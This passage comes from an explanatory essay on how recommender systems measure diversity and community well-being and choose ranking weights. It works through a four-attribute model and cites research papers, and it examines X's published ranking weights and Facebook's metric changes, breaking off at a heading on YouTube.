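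Average distance also gives a higher diversity score to a feed split between the far left and far right than to one that covers the whole range of political viewpoints. If ten posts are spread evenly along a line from −1 (far left) to 1 (far right), the average distance between them is 0.81. If five posts are at each extreme, it is 1.11.

Measured diversity also depends on whether entropy is calculated for each feed or for the whole platform. If ten users each see only their favourite of ten topics, and each has a different favourite, every feed has an entropy of zero, but the platform as a whole has 3.32 bits, the maximum for ten topics.

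Political theory can guide the choice among these measures. Stray (2020), in *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being*, describes three approaches to diverse news recommendation from Helberger and colleagues (2018). On a liberal view, diversity should help individuals find what serves their own interests. On a deliberative view, it should expose citizens to opposing arguments to make them better informed and more tolerant. On a radical view, it should give room to marginal voices that challenge established ones. On the deliberative view, one could measure how often people engage with opposing political views, or how many connections link people with different ideologies. A feed that did well on this measure might still serve readers poorly on the liberal view if they mainly wanted sports news.

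Stray also warns that distance measures describe what the system shows, not how it affects people, and cites evidence that exposure to opposing opinions can increase polarisation. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* says that there is no generally agreed definition of "diverse". One response is to let the people affected help build the measure. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* describes a procedure in which people see pairs of posts that differ in, for example, informativeness, and decide which should rank higher.

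### Community well-being

Measures of well-being usually start with individuals. The best-known question is "Overall, how satisfied are you with life as a whole these days?", which people answer on a scale from 0 to 10. According to Stray, the answers correlate with how people make major life decisions and are similarly reliable across cultures. Passing moods affect them little. This stability makes the question useful to governments comparing regions, but a poor guide for deciding what to put in a feed on a given day.

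Affect scales react faster because they ask about recent feelings, such as how happy, calm, worried or angry someone felt yesterday. A simple way to summarize the answers is to calculate a balance, the average positive rating minus the average negative one. Someone who rates happiness at 6, calm at 4, worry at 3 and anger at 1 has a balance of 5 − 2 = 3. However, a bad day at work can change the balance as easily as a bad evening online. Surveys of social trust come closer to measuring relations within a group, because they typically ask whether most people can be trusted or whether one has to be careful.

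Broader frameworks, such as the OECD's Better Life Index, combine many indicators. The index covers eleven areas of life, and its indicators include life satisfaction, the quality of people's support networks, voter turnout, air pollution and whether people feel safe walking alone at night. IEEE 7010, an engineering standard for assessing how AI systems affect well-being, collects measures from this index and other established sources. A recommender might affect support networks or turnout, but it is unlikely to affect other indicators in the index, such as the number of rooms per person. Platforms have therefore devised narrower surveys. Meta, for example, has asked users whether they experienced bullying, misinformation and other problems in the past seven days. Ranking changes affect these reports much more readily than general well-being.

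Adding up individual answers still doesn't give the well-being of a community. Everyone in a town might be happy with a feed that flatters their own side, while the town loses the ability to discuss its school budget. Averages can also mislead when the membership changes. Suppose half of a platform's users are young, with an average life satisfaction of 5, and half are older, with an average of 8. The overall average is 6.5. A year later the averages have risen to 5.2 and 8.1, but 70% of users are now young, so the overall average has fallen to 6.07 even though both groups are better off. The opposite error is more worrying, because the average rises if harassment drives the unhappiest people away. Stray similarly argues that polarisation may appear to fall because minority voices have gone silent.

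Well-being also responds slowly and slightly to changes in ranking. In Cunningham and colleagues' review, effects on broad outcomes such as well-being are typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. A common rule of thumb gives the number of people an experiment needs in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations:

people per group ≈ 16 ÷ d²

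Detecting an effect of d = 0.05 takes 6,400 people in each group, and detecting d = 0.01 takes 160,000. If 2% of people answer, the company has to ask 320,000 in each group to detect the larger effect. An average can also hide a concentrated harm, since a 1% change across all users may be a 10% change for a tenth of them.

Even a clear fall in well-being does not show that the feed caused it. IEEE 7010 recommends what amounts to comparing users with non-users before and after an algorithmic change. If satisfaction falls from 6.8 to 6.5 among users and from 6.9 to 6.8 among non-users, the estimated effect is −0.3 − (−0.1) = −0.2. This removes the influence of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a recession. Unfortunately, it also removes any effect of the feed that both groups share, which the designer wants to measure. If the feed makes a town's residents trust one another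 less, satisfaction falls among the non-users who live there too.

A/B tests can't fully isolate a recommender's effect on well-being, because people in the control group share comment threads with people in the treatment group and read posts by authors who adapt to the incentives that the main ranking sets. Cunningham and colleagues therefore caution against concluding from small or null results that platforms have no effect on well-being. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) calls long-term well-being a major open problem and divides it into defining well-being for a given context, measuring it on a live platform and optimising for outcomes that take months or years. *Challenging social media threats using collective well-being-aware recommendation algorithms* proposes a recommender that would maximise a cumulative measure of collective well-being, but such proposals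 still depend on solving the first two parts.

### What gets into the proxy

Early recommenders, including Netflix's, relied on users' ratings. Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts that designers turned to clicks and purchases because it was hard to get people to rate everything they read or watched. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on what a reader had clicked.

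An attribute probably fits easily into a ranking formula only if it can be predicted for one post and one user, because that pair is what the formula scores. Clicks can be predicted this way, and so can survey answers once a company has trained a model to predict them, which is why predicted survey answers are now common in ranking formulas. Diversity is usually added as a later adjustment because it describes a whole feed, even though it is much easier to measure than survey answers are to collect. Once posts have topic labels, a computer can calculate a feed's entropy in a fraction of a second. Community well-being is even harder to predict for a single post and user. When Facebook wanted to promote well-being, it used a count of meaningful social interactions instead, partly because general measures were too expensive to collect at scale.

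Financial incentives, rather than the difficulty of measurement, could explain which attributes platforms measure. Participants in the study of young adults' news feeds suggested that engagement metrics persist because they suit platforms' incentives, not because they reflect what users value. The two explanations are hard to separate because companies do pay for difficult measurements when they expect a return. Meta, for example, surveyed tens of thousands of people to find a question that predicts whether they will come back. Neither explanation depends on how much an attribute matters. Community well-being is hard to measure, and measuring it is unlikely to earn back the cost, so either explanation could account for its absence.

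## How should the weights be chosen?

Even an attribute that a platform can measure affects the feed only through its weight. In the four-attribute example, we can calculate exactly how much worse the wrong weights make the feed. Real weights are harder to choose because they apply to predicted actions, such as likes, which are only evidence about the attributes.

### Weights in the four-attribute example

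Suppose the agent maximises a weighted sum of the four attributes, with no negative weights. The result below is not in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, but it follows from their constraint. The feasible states form a ball of radius 10, so the agent goes as far as it can in the direction of its weights, w, and stops at the surface:

final state = 10w ÷ |w|

Here |w| is the length of w, the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Adding up the four attributes at this point gives:

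true utility = 20 cos θ

θ is the angle between w and (1, 1, 1, 1), the weights in the designer's own valuation. Doubling every weight makes no difference, because θ stays the same.

| Weights | Angle | Final state | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 0° | (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 |
| (1, 1, 0.2, 0.2) | 34° | (6.93, 6.93, 1.39, 1.39) | 16.64 |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | 45° | (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 |
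| (4, 1, 0, 0) | 53° | (9.70, 2.43, 0, 0) | 12.13 |

The weights (4, 1, 0, 0) do worse than (1, 1, 0, 0), although both proxies include only revenue and engagement quality. Giving diversity and well-being a weight of just 0.2 raises true utility by 2.5 points, which is 43% of the loss from omitting them. A small weight helps this much because the first units of a neglected attribute use very little of the budget. A weight of 5 gives the same true utility, 16.64, so the designer could be wrong by a factor of five in either direction and still do better than by omitting both attributes.

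These figures depend on the constraint squaring each attribute. If it raised each one to the power of 1.2 instead, each extra unit of an attribute would use only slightly more of the budget than the last. A weight of 0.2 would then leave diversity and well-being at 0.03% of the level of the other two attributes.

The figures also assume that the company can measure what it is weighting. Suppose it can't measure well-being and instead counts comments, which rise and fall with revenue. The intended weights of (1, 1, 0.2, 0.2) then have the same effect as (1.2, 1, 0.2, 0), and true utility ends at 15.24. The company would have done slightly better, at 15.40, by giving well-being no weight.

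In tests on past data, the delivery company DoorDash found that giving relevance a modest weight in its product search improved relevance substantially and barely affected how well the system ranked purchases (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026, *Joint Optimization of Relevance and Engagement in Multi-Task Ranking for E-Commerce*). Shoppers often click on popular or cheap items that don't match what they searched for, so the company added relevance to a weighted sum of predicted clicks, additions to the cart and purchases. To measure relevance, it used a language model, trained on about 600,000 human judgements, to label over 100 million pairs of searches and items. Training the ranking model to predict relevance without including the prediction in the score raised relevance only from 0.812 to 0.823, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking.

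In a three-week live test, the version with relevance in its score raised the value of orders by 0.5%. But relevance and sales tend to rise together because people tend to buy what they were looking for, while community well-being and ad revenue may not rise together.

### Choosing weights for users

A ranking score usually contains several signals of the same thing, such as clicks, likes and watch time. Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, ask how much each signal should count. Their model has one user and two content producers, each with one item. The user would value one item more than the other on reflection, and the platform wants to rank that item first. For each item and each behaviour, it has a prediction:

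prediction = value + bias + noise + producer's effort

Bias is the part of the behaviour that doesn't reflect value, such as a response to a sensational picture. Noise comes from limited training data, and effort is what the producer does to attract that behaviour without improving the item.

Three properties of a behaviour matter in this model. Value-faithfulness is how much more the user tends to do it with the better item than with the worse one. Likes are probably more value-faithful than clicks, because people click on many things they turn out not to value. Noisiness is the variance of the prediction, and strategy-robustness is how hard it is for a producer to manipulate the behaviour.

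For the user, the best weights follow a simple rule:

weight ∝ value-faithfulness ÷ variance

For example, suppose clicks have a value-faithfulness of 1 and a variance of 1, while likes have a value-faithfulness of 2 and a variance of 8. The best weight for a like is then a quarter of the weight for a click, even though likes are more faithful.

| Weights | Click | Like | Chance that the better item ranks first |
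|---|---|---|---|
| Best weights | 1 | 0.25 | 81% |
| Clicks only | 1 | 0 | 76% |
| Proportional to value-faithfulness | 1 | 2 | 73% |
| Likes only | 0 | 1 | 69% |

Weighting by value-faithfulness alone does worse here than ignoring likes, because a large weight amplifies the noise as well as the signal. The proof resembles the cosine calculation. If we rescale each behaviour by its noise, the best weights point in the same direction as the value-faithfulness scores.

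The rule gives more weight to signals with plenty of data. Survey answers may be the most faithful signal a platform has, but they are among the scarcest. If that scarcity makes predictions of the answers very noisy, the rule gives them a low weight, which would rise if the platform collected more answers.

The rule also has only one goal, to show a user the item they would value more. It could help a company estimate engagement quality from several signals, but it can't determine how much weight engagement quality should have relative to diversity or community well-being.

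### How producers respond

Content producers adapt to the weights. Milli and colleagues cite leaked Facebook documents in which political parties in the EU complained that a ranking change had forced them to be more negative. After YouTube shifted its focus from views to watch time, it warned creators that some of their tactics, such as making videos shorter, might backfire.

In the model, two producers each put effort into a behaviour in proportion to its weight divided by the difficulty of manipulating it. If clicks and likes have equal weights but clicks are four times easier to manipulate, producers put four times as much effort into clicks. Both producers make the same effort, so the ranking is the same as if neither had tried. The best weights for the user therefore don't depend on how easy a behaviour is to manipulate.

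Producers would still prefer different weights, because they put effort into this useless contest. Their average welfare is highest when the weights favour behaviours that reflect value faithfully and are hard to manipulate. They waste the most effort at some intermediate level of prediction noise. If predictions are extremely noisy, the ranking is close to a lottery and manipulation is pointless, and if they are extremely accurate, a little manipulation can't change the result.

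The claim that manipulation leaves users unharmed is hard to apply to a real feed. It requires manipulation to be equally easy for both producers, but a tabloid may find it much easier to write misleading headlines than a local newspaper does. The model also counts only which item ranks first, so it leaves out the harm to users when both headlines become misleading or both parties become nastier, which may be the main harm to community well-being.

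Effort can also benefit users, and Milli and colleagues note that their result would not hold if so. *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity* (2026) studies this case. Producers put effort into making better content, and user welfare is the expected quality of what the platform recommends. The ranking rule then also affects users by changing how much quality is worth producing.

### A test on Facebook links

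Milli and colleagues applied their rule for users to about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. The data included the number of views and reactions for each link, with random noise added to protect privacy. The six possible reactions were like, love, haha, wow, sorry and anger. The researchers assumed that a love reaction meant the user valued the link, and they set the value-faithfulness of every other reaction to its correlation with love.

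They compared three sets of weights. One followed their rule, one used value-faithfulness alone, and one was Facebook's own, which counted each emoji reaction as five likes. For the first two, they estimated the weights from one month of 2017 and used them to rank the next month's links. They included only links with at least 100,000 views, which accounted for 90% of all link views.

Their rule put the most weight on love and wow, and its top links had the highest total user value of the three. Those links also contained less misinformation, as judged by Facebook's outside fact-checkers, and came from better-quality websites. The gain in user value is partly built in, because the researchers defined value by the same reactions they used for ranking. The results for misinformation and website quality are more impressive because neither was part of that definition.

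However, this only reordered old data, and nobody saw the new rankings, so readers and publishers could not react to them. The weights were the same for every user, and the score left out clicks, comments and shares. The privacy noise may also have affected the weights, because Facebook added about twice as much to likes as to the other reactions. In separate simulations with many items, the rule came close to the best weights when all the valued items attracted similar engagement, but was less accurate when engagement varied between them.

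*Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), which examines X's ranking, argues that any weighted sum lets quick reactions substitute for considered ones at a fixed rate. If a reply has five times the weight of a like, a post with a 25% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores the same as one with a 5% chance of a reply and no chance of a like. Changing the weights changes the rate but still allows the substitution. It is less clear which actions are considered ones, since Epstein and colleagues found almost no relation between X users' values and the posts they replied to, which suggests that many replies are quick reactions too.

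### How companies set weights now

Employees usually choose the weights, using A/B tests, user surveys and their own judgement. In *ReAlign* (Yan and Li, 2025), a recommender design from the finance company Intuit Credit Karma, the software learns how much each action should count in training. But people set each action's "business importance weight" by hand, so the target is whatever they think the product should achieve.

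Setting weights by hand is slow. A new set often takes weeks or months to go from idea to launch, according to *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (Zhou, He and colleagues, 2026). Meanwhile, engineers keep retraining the prediction model, so weights that suited the old predictions may not suit the new ones.

Google has automated much of the work of choosing weights for Discover, its feed of articles and videos. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes language-model agents that propose weights, criticise one another's proposals and prepare live tests, which people review before the tests start. The agents try to improve the company's main metrics, including engagement, while keeping other metrics above set minimums. New weights in the main ranking stage raised two engagement metrics by 0.62% and 0.19%, but a diversity metric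 by only 0.06%. When the agents adjusted the settings of a later stage devoted to diversity, that metric rose by 3.43% and engagement rose slightly.

Other companies let a model learn how to combine the predictions. Xia and colleagues describe how the industry first tried out a grid of possible weights, then used statistical search methods that need fewer trials, and later moved to neural networks that combine the predictions differently for each user. Their own network at Kuaishou has no fixed weights in the score, but its training target still has them, and they give accuracy on likes the same importance as accuracy on purchases.

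Pinterest's system, described by Zhou and colleagues, chooses two weights for each request, one for saving a post and one for seeing related posts. It learned to do this from a small share of traffic, where it tried 49 combinations of weights at random. People still control the balance between the two goals with a single setting. In live tests, one setting raised saves by 2.26% and lowered views of related posts by 0.21%, while another raised saves by 0.66% and views by 0.30%. The system optimizes engagement on the current request, and the researchers acknowledge that it doesn't account for whether users come back.

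### The metric above the weights

Automatic tuning requires someone to decide what counts as an improvement. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) describes two levels of optimisation. At the lower level, a model maximises a proxy reward. At the upper level, engineers or software agents adjust the system to raise the company's main metrics, which the paper treats as the true goal. But these metrics can also omit attributes the designer values.

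In the four-attribute example, suppose a company using the weights (1, 1, 0, 0) tests (1, 1, 0.2, 0.2), and its metric is revenue plus engagement quality. Once the agent has fully optimised each version, the metric is 14.14 for the old weights and 13.87 for the new ones. The company rejects the new weights because they lower its metric by 1.9%, although they would raise true utility by 18%. If it keeps testing, it will settle on weights that match the metric, with zeros for diversity and community well-being. True utility then depends on the angle between the metric and the designer's valuation, and better tuning can't raise it.

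Taobao, a Chinese shopping platform, provides unusually direct evidence that learned weights change with the target. In *DCEO*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model to divide a total weight of 1 among 17 predictions about clicks and purchases. They then changed only the target and retrained it. The table shows the average weights for three of the predictions.

| Target over four days | Click | Purchase above 10 after a click | Purchase above 1,000 after a click |
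|---|---|---|---|
| Number of clicks | 0.999 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Number of purchases | 0.531 | 0.256 | 0.000 |
| Total spending | 0.404 | 0.154 | 0.205 |

When the target was clicks, the model gave purchases almost no weight, even though it had good predictions of them. It gave weight to expensive purchases only when the target was spending.

Pinterest saw a similar effect when language-model agents edited the internal parameters of a model that selects candidate posts. The agents chose their edits to improve a target metric, although these parameters are different from the weights in a ranking score. *Weight Coding* (2026) reports that in live tests, edits chosen to improve all kinds of engagement led people to open more posts but sometimes save fewer. Edits chosen to increase saves raised the number of posts from that model that each user saved by 8.4% to 10.7%.

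A longer-term metric can capture part of what a short-term one omits. If unhappy users eventually leave, for example, a metric that includes future revenue will partly reflect well-being. In the four-attribute example, a metric that counted diversity and well-being at a fifth of their true importance would give weights of (1, 1, 0.2, 0.2) and a true utility of 16.64.

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest uses an automatic search to find weights that improve retention while keeping immediate engagement about the same. One change lowered the scores of posts that people were likely to open and close again within a second. The feed's overall metrics improved at first, which would have supported keeping the change, but longer measurement found that engagement and retention were getting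 worse among users outside Pinterest's core group. The team shortened the limit to half a second for these users and tuned the weights again. In a month-long test, the trends were then positive for both groups.

Retention takes too long to observe for everyday tuning, so companies look for early signs of it. Wang and colleagues found that people who save posts and explore related ones have longer sessions, and that people with longer sessions return sooner. They point out that this evidence is observational. Keen users may do more of everything, in which case pushing people into longer sessions wouldn't make them return sooner.

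Zhang and colleagues try to avoid this mistake by choosing weights according to how much spending would rise if the weighted score rose by 5%. They estimated this rise at 5.3% for the weights they chose and 2.2% for weights that merely predicted high spending. These estimates come from past behaviour and could be wrong if something the platform doesn't record affects both the score and spending. In a 41-day live test, the method raised spending by 0.36% compared with the platform's usual measure of expected sales. The method's target covers only four days of spending, which is probably too short to detect users slowly tiring of the platform.

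## What do real platforms add up, and what happened when they changed it?

X offers the clearest view of a real ranking score because anyone can read its formula and, since August 2026, most of the numbers in it. Evidence about Facebook and YouTube comes mainly from leaked documents, research papers and the companies' own accounts. But both companies openly changed what they were optimising, and some of what followed is documented.

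### The terms in X's score

PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reports that X's owner, Elon Musk, promised in January 2026 to publish the code that chooses ordinary posts and ads, and to update it every four weeks. X made the first release on January 20 and a major update on May 15, almost four months later.

Both releases use the weighted sum set out earlier. X's notes to the May release list fifteen predicted actions. Eleven are positive: liking, replying, reposting, quoting, clicking, visiting the author's profile, watching a video, enlarging a picture, sharing, lingering on the post and following the author. Four are negative: choosing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* gives the same list for January and adds that a video counts once the user has played more than half of it.

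heise complained in January that readers could see that a block counts against a post and a reply counts for it, but not by how much. The May notes also give the formula without numbers. X added its working weights on August 13, and Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"), listed the main ones. Twitter had published weights once before, in 2023, and PostEverywhere, which sells social media tools, reproduces them.

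| Predicted action | Weight in 2023 | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply that the author responds to | 75 | – |
| Follow the author | – | 4 |
| Send in a direct message | – | 5 |
| Copy the link to share it | – | 20 |
| "Not interested" | −74 | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | (included above) | −58.8 |
| Block the author | (included above) | −31.2 |
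| Report | −369 | −234 |

A dash means the list has no such term. In 2023, *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, valued a reply at 27 retweets. But at the weights shown here, a reply was worth 27 likes, or 13.5 retweets. Twitter changed the file at least once soon after publishing it, so the centre may have seen different numbers.

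After the August release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The next day, X explained in the code that the weights multiply the probability that the viewer will take each action, not the number of people who have already taken it. On average, a viewer is over a thousand times less likely to report a post than to like it, so reports would hardly affect the ranking if their weight were small.

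The table applies X's August weights to the woodworking lesson and the filmed quarrel. The probabilities are again invented, and the table leaves out the other actions.

| Action | Weight | Lesson: probability | Lesson: points | Quarrel: probability | Quarrel: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 10% | 0.050 | 4% | 0.020 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.010 | 2% | 0.100 |
| Copy link | 20 | 0.2% | 0.040 | 0.2% | 0.040 |
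| "Not interested" | −43.2 | 0.05% | −0.022 | 0.1% | −0.043 |
| Report | −234 | 0.001% | −0.002 | 0.005% | −0.012 |
| Total | | | 0.076 | | 0.105 |

The quarrel ranks first, although the viewer is twice as likely to choose "not interested" and five times as likely to report it. Its lead comes entirely from replies. A small rise in a negative prediction could reverse the order. If the chance of the viewer choosing "not interested" on the quarrel rose from 0.1% to 0.2%, its score would fall to 0.062, below the lesson's. With the 2023 weights, which had no term for copied links, the same predictions would give the lesson 0.036 and the quarrel 0.198.

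Scores like these have no natural unit. In 2023 Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by between two and four. Arvind Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, warned that this could multiply a post's reach by less than two or more than four, depending on the user and the tweet. Narayanan also argued that training data matters much more than code, since two algorithms trained on the same data usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. Readers can therefore learn from the weights what X rewards, but not which posts benefit.

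### What X does after adding up

X handles diversity mostly after the sum. It multiplies the score of each post by a number that depends on n, how many posts by the same author already rank above it. skills.sh's *x algo scoring* quotes the formula from the code, and with the settings from August it becomes:

multiplier = 0.75 × 0.5ⁿ + 0.25

An author's best post keeps its full score, the next keeps 62.5%, the one after that keeps 43.75%, and no post keeps less than 25%. Suppose one author has three posts that each score 0.10, and another author has one that scores 0.07. The first author's posts now score 0.10, 0.063 and 0.044, so the other author's post moves from fourth place to second.

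This discount depends only on who wrote a post. If ten accounts each post once about the same quarrel, none of those posts is discounted. A later step handles that case by choosing, from roughly the top 150 posts, a set that combines high scores with low similarity. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that one setting controls the balance between score and variety. At 1 only the scores would matter, and at 0 only variety would. X had it at 0.65 in August.

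Other adjustments affect diversity less directly. X multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the user doesn't follow by 0.75, which favours familiar accounts. It applies the same multiplier to replies and reposts from accounts the user follows. But it can also favour lesser-known authors by lifting one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth or sixteenth place.

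X inserts ads last, and only among posts that are suitable to appear next to them. Advertisers' preferences can therefore move ordinary posts up or down, even though the score has no term for advertising.

### X's terms and the four attributes

| Attribute | What stands for it in X's feed |
|---|---|
| Ad revenue | No term in the score; time spent contributes indirectly, and ads enter at the end |
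| Engagement quality | Replies, shares, follows and the negative actions, as rough evidence |
| Diversity | Adjustments after scoring |
| Community well-being | No term in the score; filters remove or hide some harmful posts |

Likes, clicks, enlarged pictures and video views are plain engagement. The larger weights on other actions look more like attempts to capture quality, because someone who copies a link and sends it to a friend probably found the post worth passing on. But the weights also depend on how rare an action is, so a large weight doesn't prove that X considers the action a better sign of quality. Replies are especially doubtful evidence of quality. They get ten times the weight of likes, but Epstein and colleagues found that the posts users replied to matched their values much less closely than the posts they liked.

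X also counts time. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found that in August, a yes-or-no prediction of whether the user will linger had a weight of zero, while each predicted second had a weight of 0.004. If the prediction enters the sum in plain seconds, ten predicted seconds add 0.04, as much as an 8% chance of a like. Narayanan had been glad to see no prediction of this kind in Twitter's 2023 formula, because people stare at trashy content they would never choose to share. The 2023 formula did reward opening a conversation and staying for two minutes, but the user had to click to open it.

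The closest thing to a revenue term was the 2023 boost for paying subscribers. It gave people a reason to subscribe, so it supported subscription revenue rather than ad revenue.

The report term in the score is the predicted chance that this particular viewer will report the post, so it doesn't represent the community, even though people often report posts on behalf of others. Suppose an account publishes a post mocking a religious minority, and its followers love it. Their predicted chance of reporting the post is close to zero, so the term barely lowers the post's rank in their feeds. Antipov cites X's explanation that a negative reaction mainly affects recommendations to people with similar behaviour. This protects users from coordinated false reports, but it also means that objections from the people a post harms may hardly affect whether it is recommended to people who enjoy it.

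X deals with such posts mostly through a separate set of labels for spam, abuse, incitement to hatred, violent speech and other problems. Depending on the label, X removes the post from the feed, puts a warning in front of it or stops recommending it to strangers. In the four-attribute model, this works more like a minimum standard than a term in the sum, because a post that narrowly avoids a label isn't penalized for being nasty.

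### Changes at X since the summer

In July 2026 X increased the reach of posts from mutual followers, people who follow each other. Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users’ mutuals*, thought it odd that such a change was needed. X raised the weight of a predicted reply from 5 to 20 for original posts by mutual followers and left the other terms unchanged. A mutual follower's post with a 2% chance of a reply gains 0.3 in score, while one with a 0.1% chance gains only 0.015. The change therefore favours mutual followers who start conversations and does little for those who post things people enjoy without replying, such as holiday photographs.

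On October 20 Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported two more changes. Musk had said that X was improving its predictions of how long people view a post and was starting to identify posts they read in full. The formula already included viewing time, though some headlines presented the changes as a move away from likes and reposts. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) points out that X had not explained the rollout or how much the new predictions would count. Finishing a post sounds like better evidence of quality than pausing on it, but it also favours short posts, because a reader can finish two lines without meaning to.

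In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, Mick tracks the public code release by release as an ordinary user, so these details are one outsider's reading. The weight of "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −47.52 in late September and had reached −55.72 by early December, which Mick describes as a heavier penalty. But the weight of a like rose faster, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty became slightly lighter relative to likes. One "not interested" offset 86 likes in August and 79 in December. The penalty did become heavier relative to that for a report, which stayed at −234.

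X has also begun to label posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to the description in the code, X doesn't count predicted replies when it ranks a post labelled as reply bait. Mick couldn't confirm that this was active, because the final switch isn't public. The labels address the problem that Milli and colleagues modelled, in which producers put effort into whatever earns a high weight. They also add another layer of measurement, because a classifier has to distinguish posts that fish for replies from sincere questions.

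The code also contains a penalty that is switched off. It would cut the score of a stranger's post by 70% if the post got more than seven reposts per hundred likes, or far more link clicks than usual. X calls this "negativity", which makes it the closest thing in the feed to a measure of harm to the community. The penalty is a reasonable way to catch outrage, which people repost without liking, but it could also penalize flood warnings and appeals for missing children, which people share in the same way. It would miss a quarrel that attracted hundreds of hostile replies but few reposts.

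### Facebook's meaningful social interactions

Facebook's best-known change of metric dates from 2018, and the weights it used then don't describe the present feed. In January of that year, Mark Zuckerberg announced that the company's product teams would switch from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more meaningful social interactions. He gave two reasons. Users had complained that posts from businesses and media were crowding out those from friends and family. The company had also reviewed research suggesting that keeping in touch with people one cares about is good for well-being, while passively reading or watching may not be.

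Zuckerberg expected time on Facebook and some kinds of engagement to fall. The company said changes it made in late 2017, including showing fewer viral videos, had already cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, or roughly 5%. This suggests that Facebook cared about more than watch time.

Leaked documents later pointed to another motive, which was to reverse a decline in interaction. In September 2021 Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the Wall Street Journal that users had been commenting, liking and resharing less during 2017, and that some employees feared people would eventually stop using Facebook. This motive is compatible with improving well-being, but success would be measured differently for each. Counting comments could show whether the decline had reversed, but not whether the conversations left people better off.

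Facebook's internal point system gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and thirty for a significant comment, message or reshare. It also applied multipliers that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers. Before multipliers, an argument with four significant comments earned 120 points, more than a photograph with a hundred likes.

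The points were a higher-level measure than the ranking weights, because the company used them to measure its success and help decide which changes to launch. Although the metric's name included the word "meaningful", the points depended on the type of interaction and who took part, so a long message of condolence and a long insult both earned thirty points.

### What Facebook's researchers found

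According to the Journal, Facebook's data scientists warned of "unhealthy side effects on important slices of public content", such as politics and news. They found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshares. Some of the problems came from publishers adapting to the change. Some European political parties complained of being pushed to be more negative, and one in Poland said its posts had gone from an even split between positive and negative to 80% negative.

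Jonah Peretti, then BuzzFeed's chief executive, complained to Facebook about the same pressure. A BuzzFeed list of things that "almost all white people are guilty of saying" had drawn thousands of shares and comments, many from people arguing about race. BuzzFeed's articles on self-care and animals did much worse.

These reports are evidence of a bad incentive, but they don't measure its effect on society. Political parties have other reasons to turn negative, and publishers who lose traffic have an interest in blaming the algorithm. The internal researchers had better data, but leaked memos show what some employees concluded, not necessarily what the company accepted.

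Facebook disputed the broader charge. Its spokesman Andy Stone said that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions and that partisan division in the United States had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Lars Backstrom, a vice-president of engineering, said that people would find ways to exploit any optimisation and that the company had an integrity team to find and reduce such problems. Both points are fair, but neither shows that the metric measured what it was named for.

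To reduce harm, Facebook gave predicted reshares less weight for posts about politics and health, and employees proposed extending the change to other subjects. The Journal reported that, according to an employee's summary of an April 2020 meeting, Zuckerberg was open to testing the extension, but the company wouldn't launch it if it materially reduced meaningful social interactions, the metric Facebook had adopted to promote well-being.

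In a 2020 article on community well-being, written before the leak, Jonathan Stray describes the 2018 change as one of two cases in which a large platform appears to have built well-being into its objectives. He recommends choosing a metric with the people it affects, using it to manage teams or algorithms, and then checking the outcomes and adapting. Facebook clearly did the second step, and its researchers checked some of the outcomes, but the company was slow to adapt.

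### The angry reaction

Facebook introduced five emoji reactions alongside the like in 2016. From 2017 its ranking counted each reaction as five likes, because posts that drew many reactions tended to keep people active. In October 2021 Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post reported on the change using the leaked documents. One employee had warned early on that favouring controversial posts might let in more spam, abuse and clickbait, and a colleague had agreed that it was possible.

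In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. Facebook lowered the weights in stages:

| Date | Angry reaction | Love reaction |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 likes | 5 likes |
| 2018 | 4 likes | 4 likes |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 likes | 1.5 likes |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 likes |

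A post with 200 likes and 100 angry reactions would have counted as 700 likes under the first of these weights and as 200 under the last. This example uses actual reactions for simplicity, but the ranking used predicted ones. In the same round of changes, Facebook also stopped counting single-character comments.

After Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to zero, the data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence. Their level of activity didn't change. Facebook told the Post that it was still working to understand which content creates negative experiences, including content with a disproportionate number of angry reactions, and to reduce its spread.

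People use the angry reaction to support a friend who has been mistreated, or to express anger at the event in a news report rather than at the report itself, so it doesn't always mean they dislike the post. Setting the weight at zero treats the reaction as uninformative. That was probably safer than a negative weight, which would have let groups reduce the reach of a report on corruption by clicking the angry face.

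### YouTube from clicks to satisfaction

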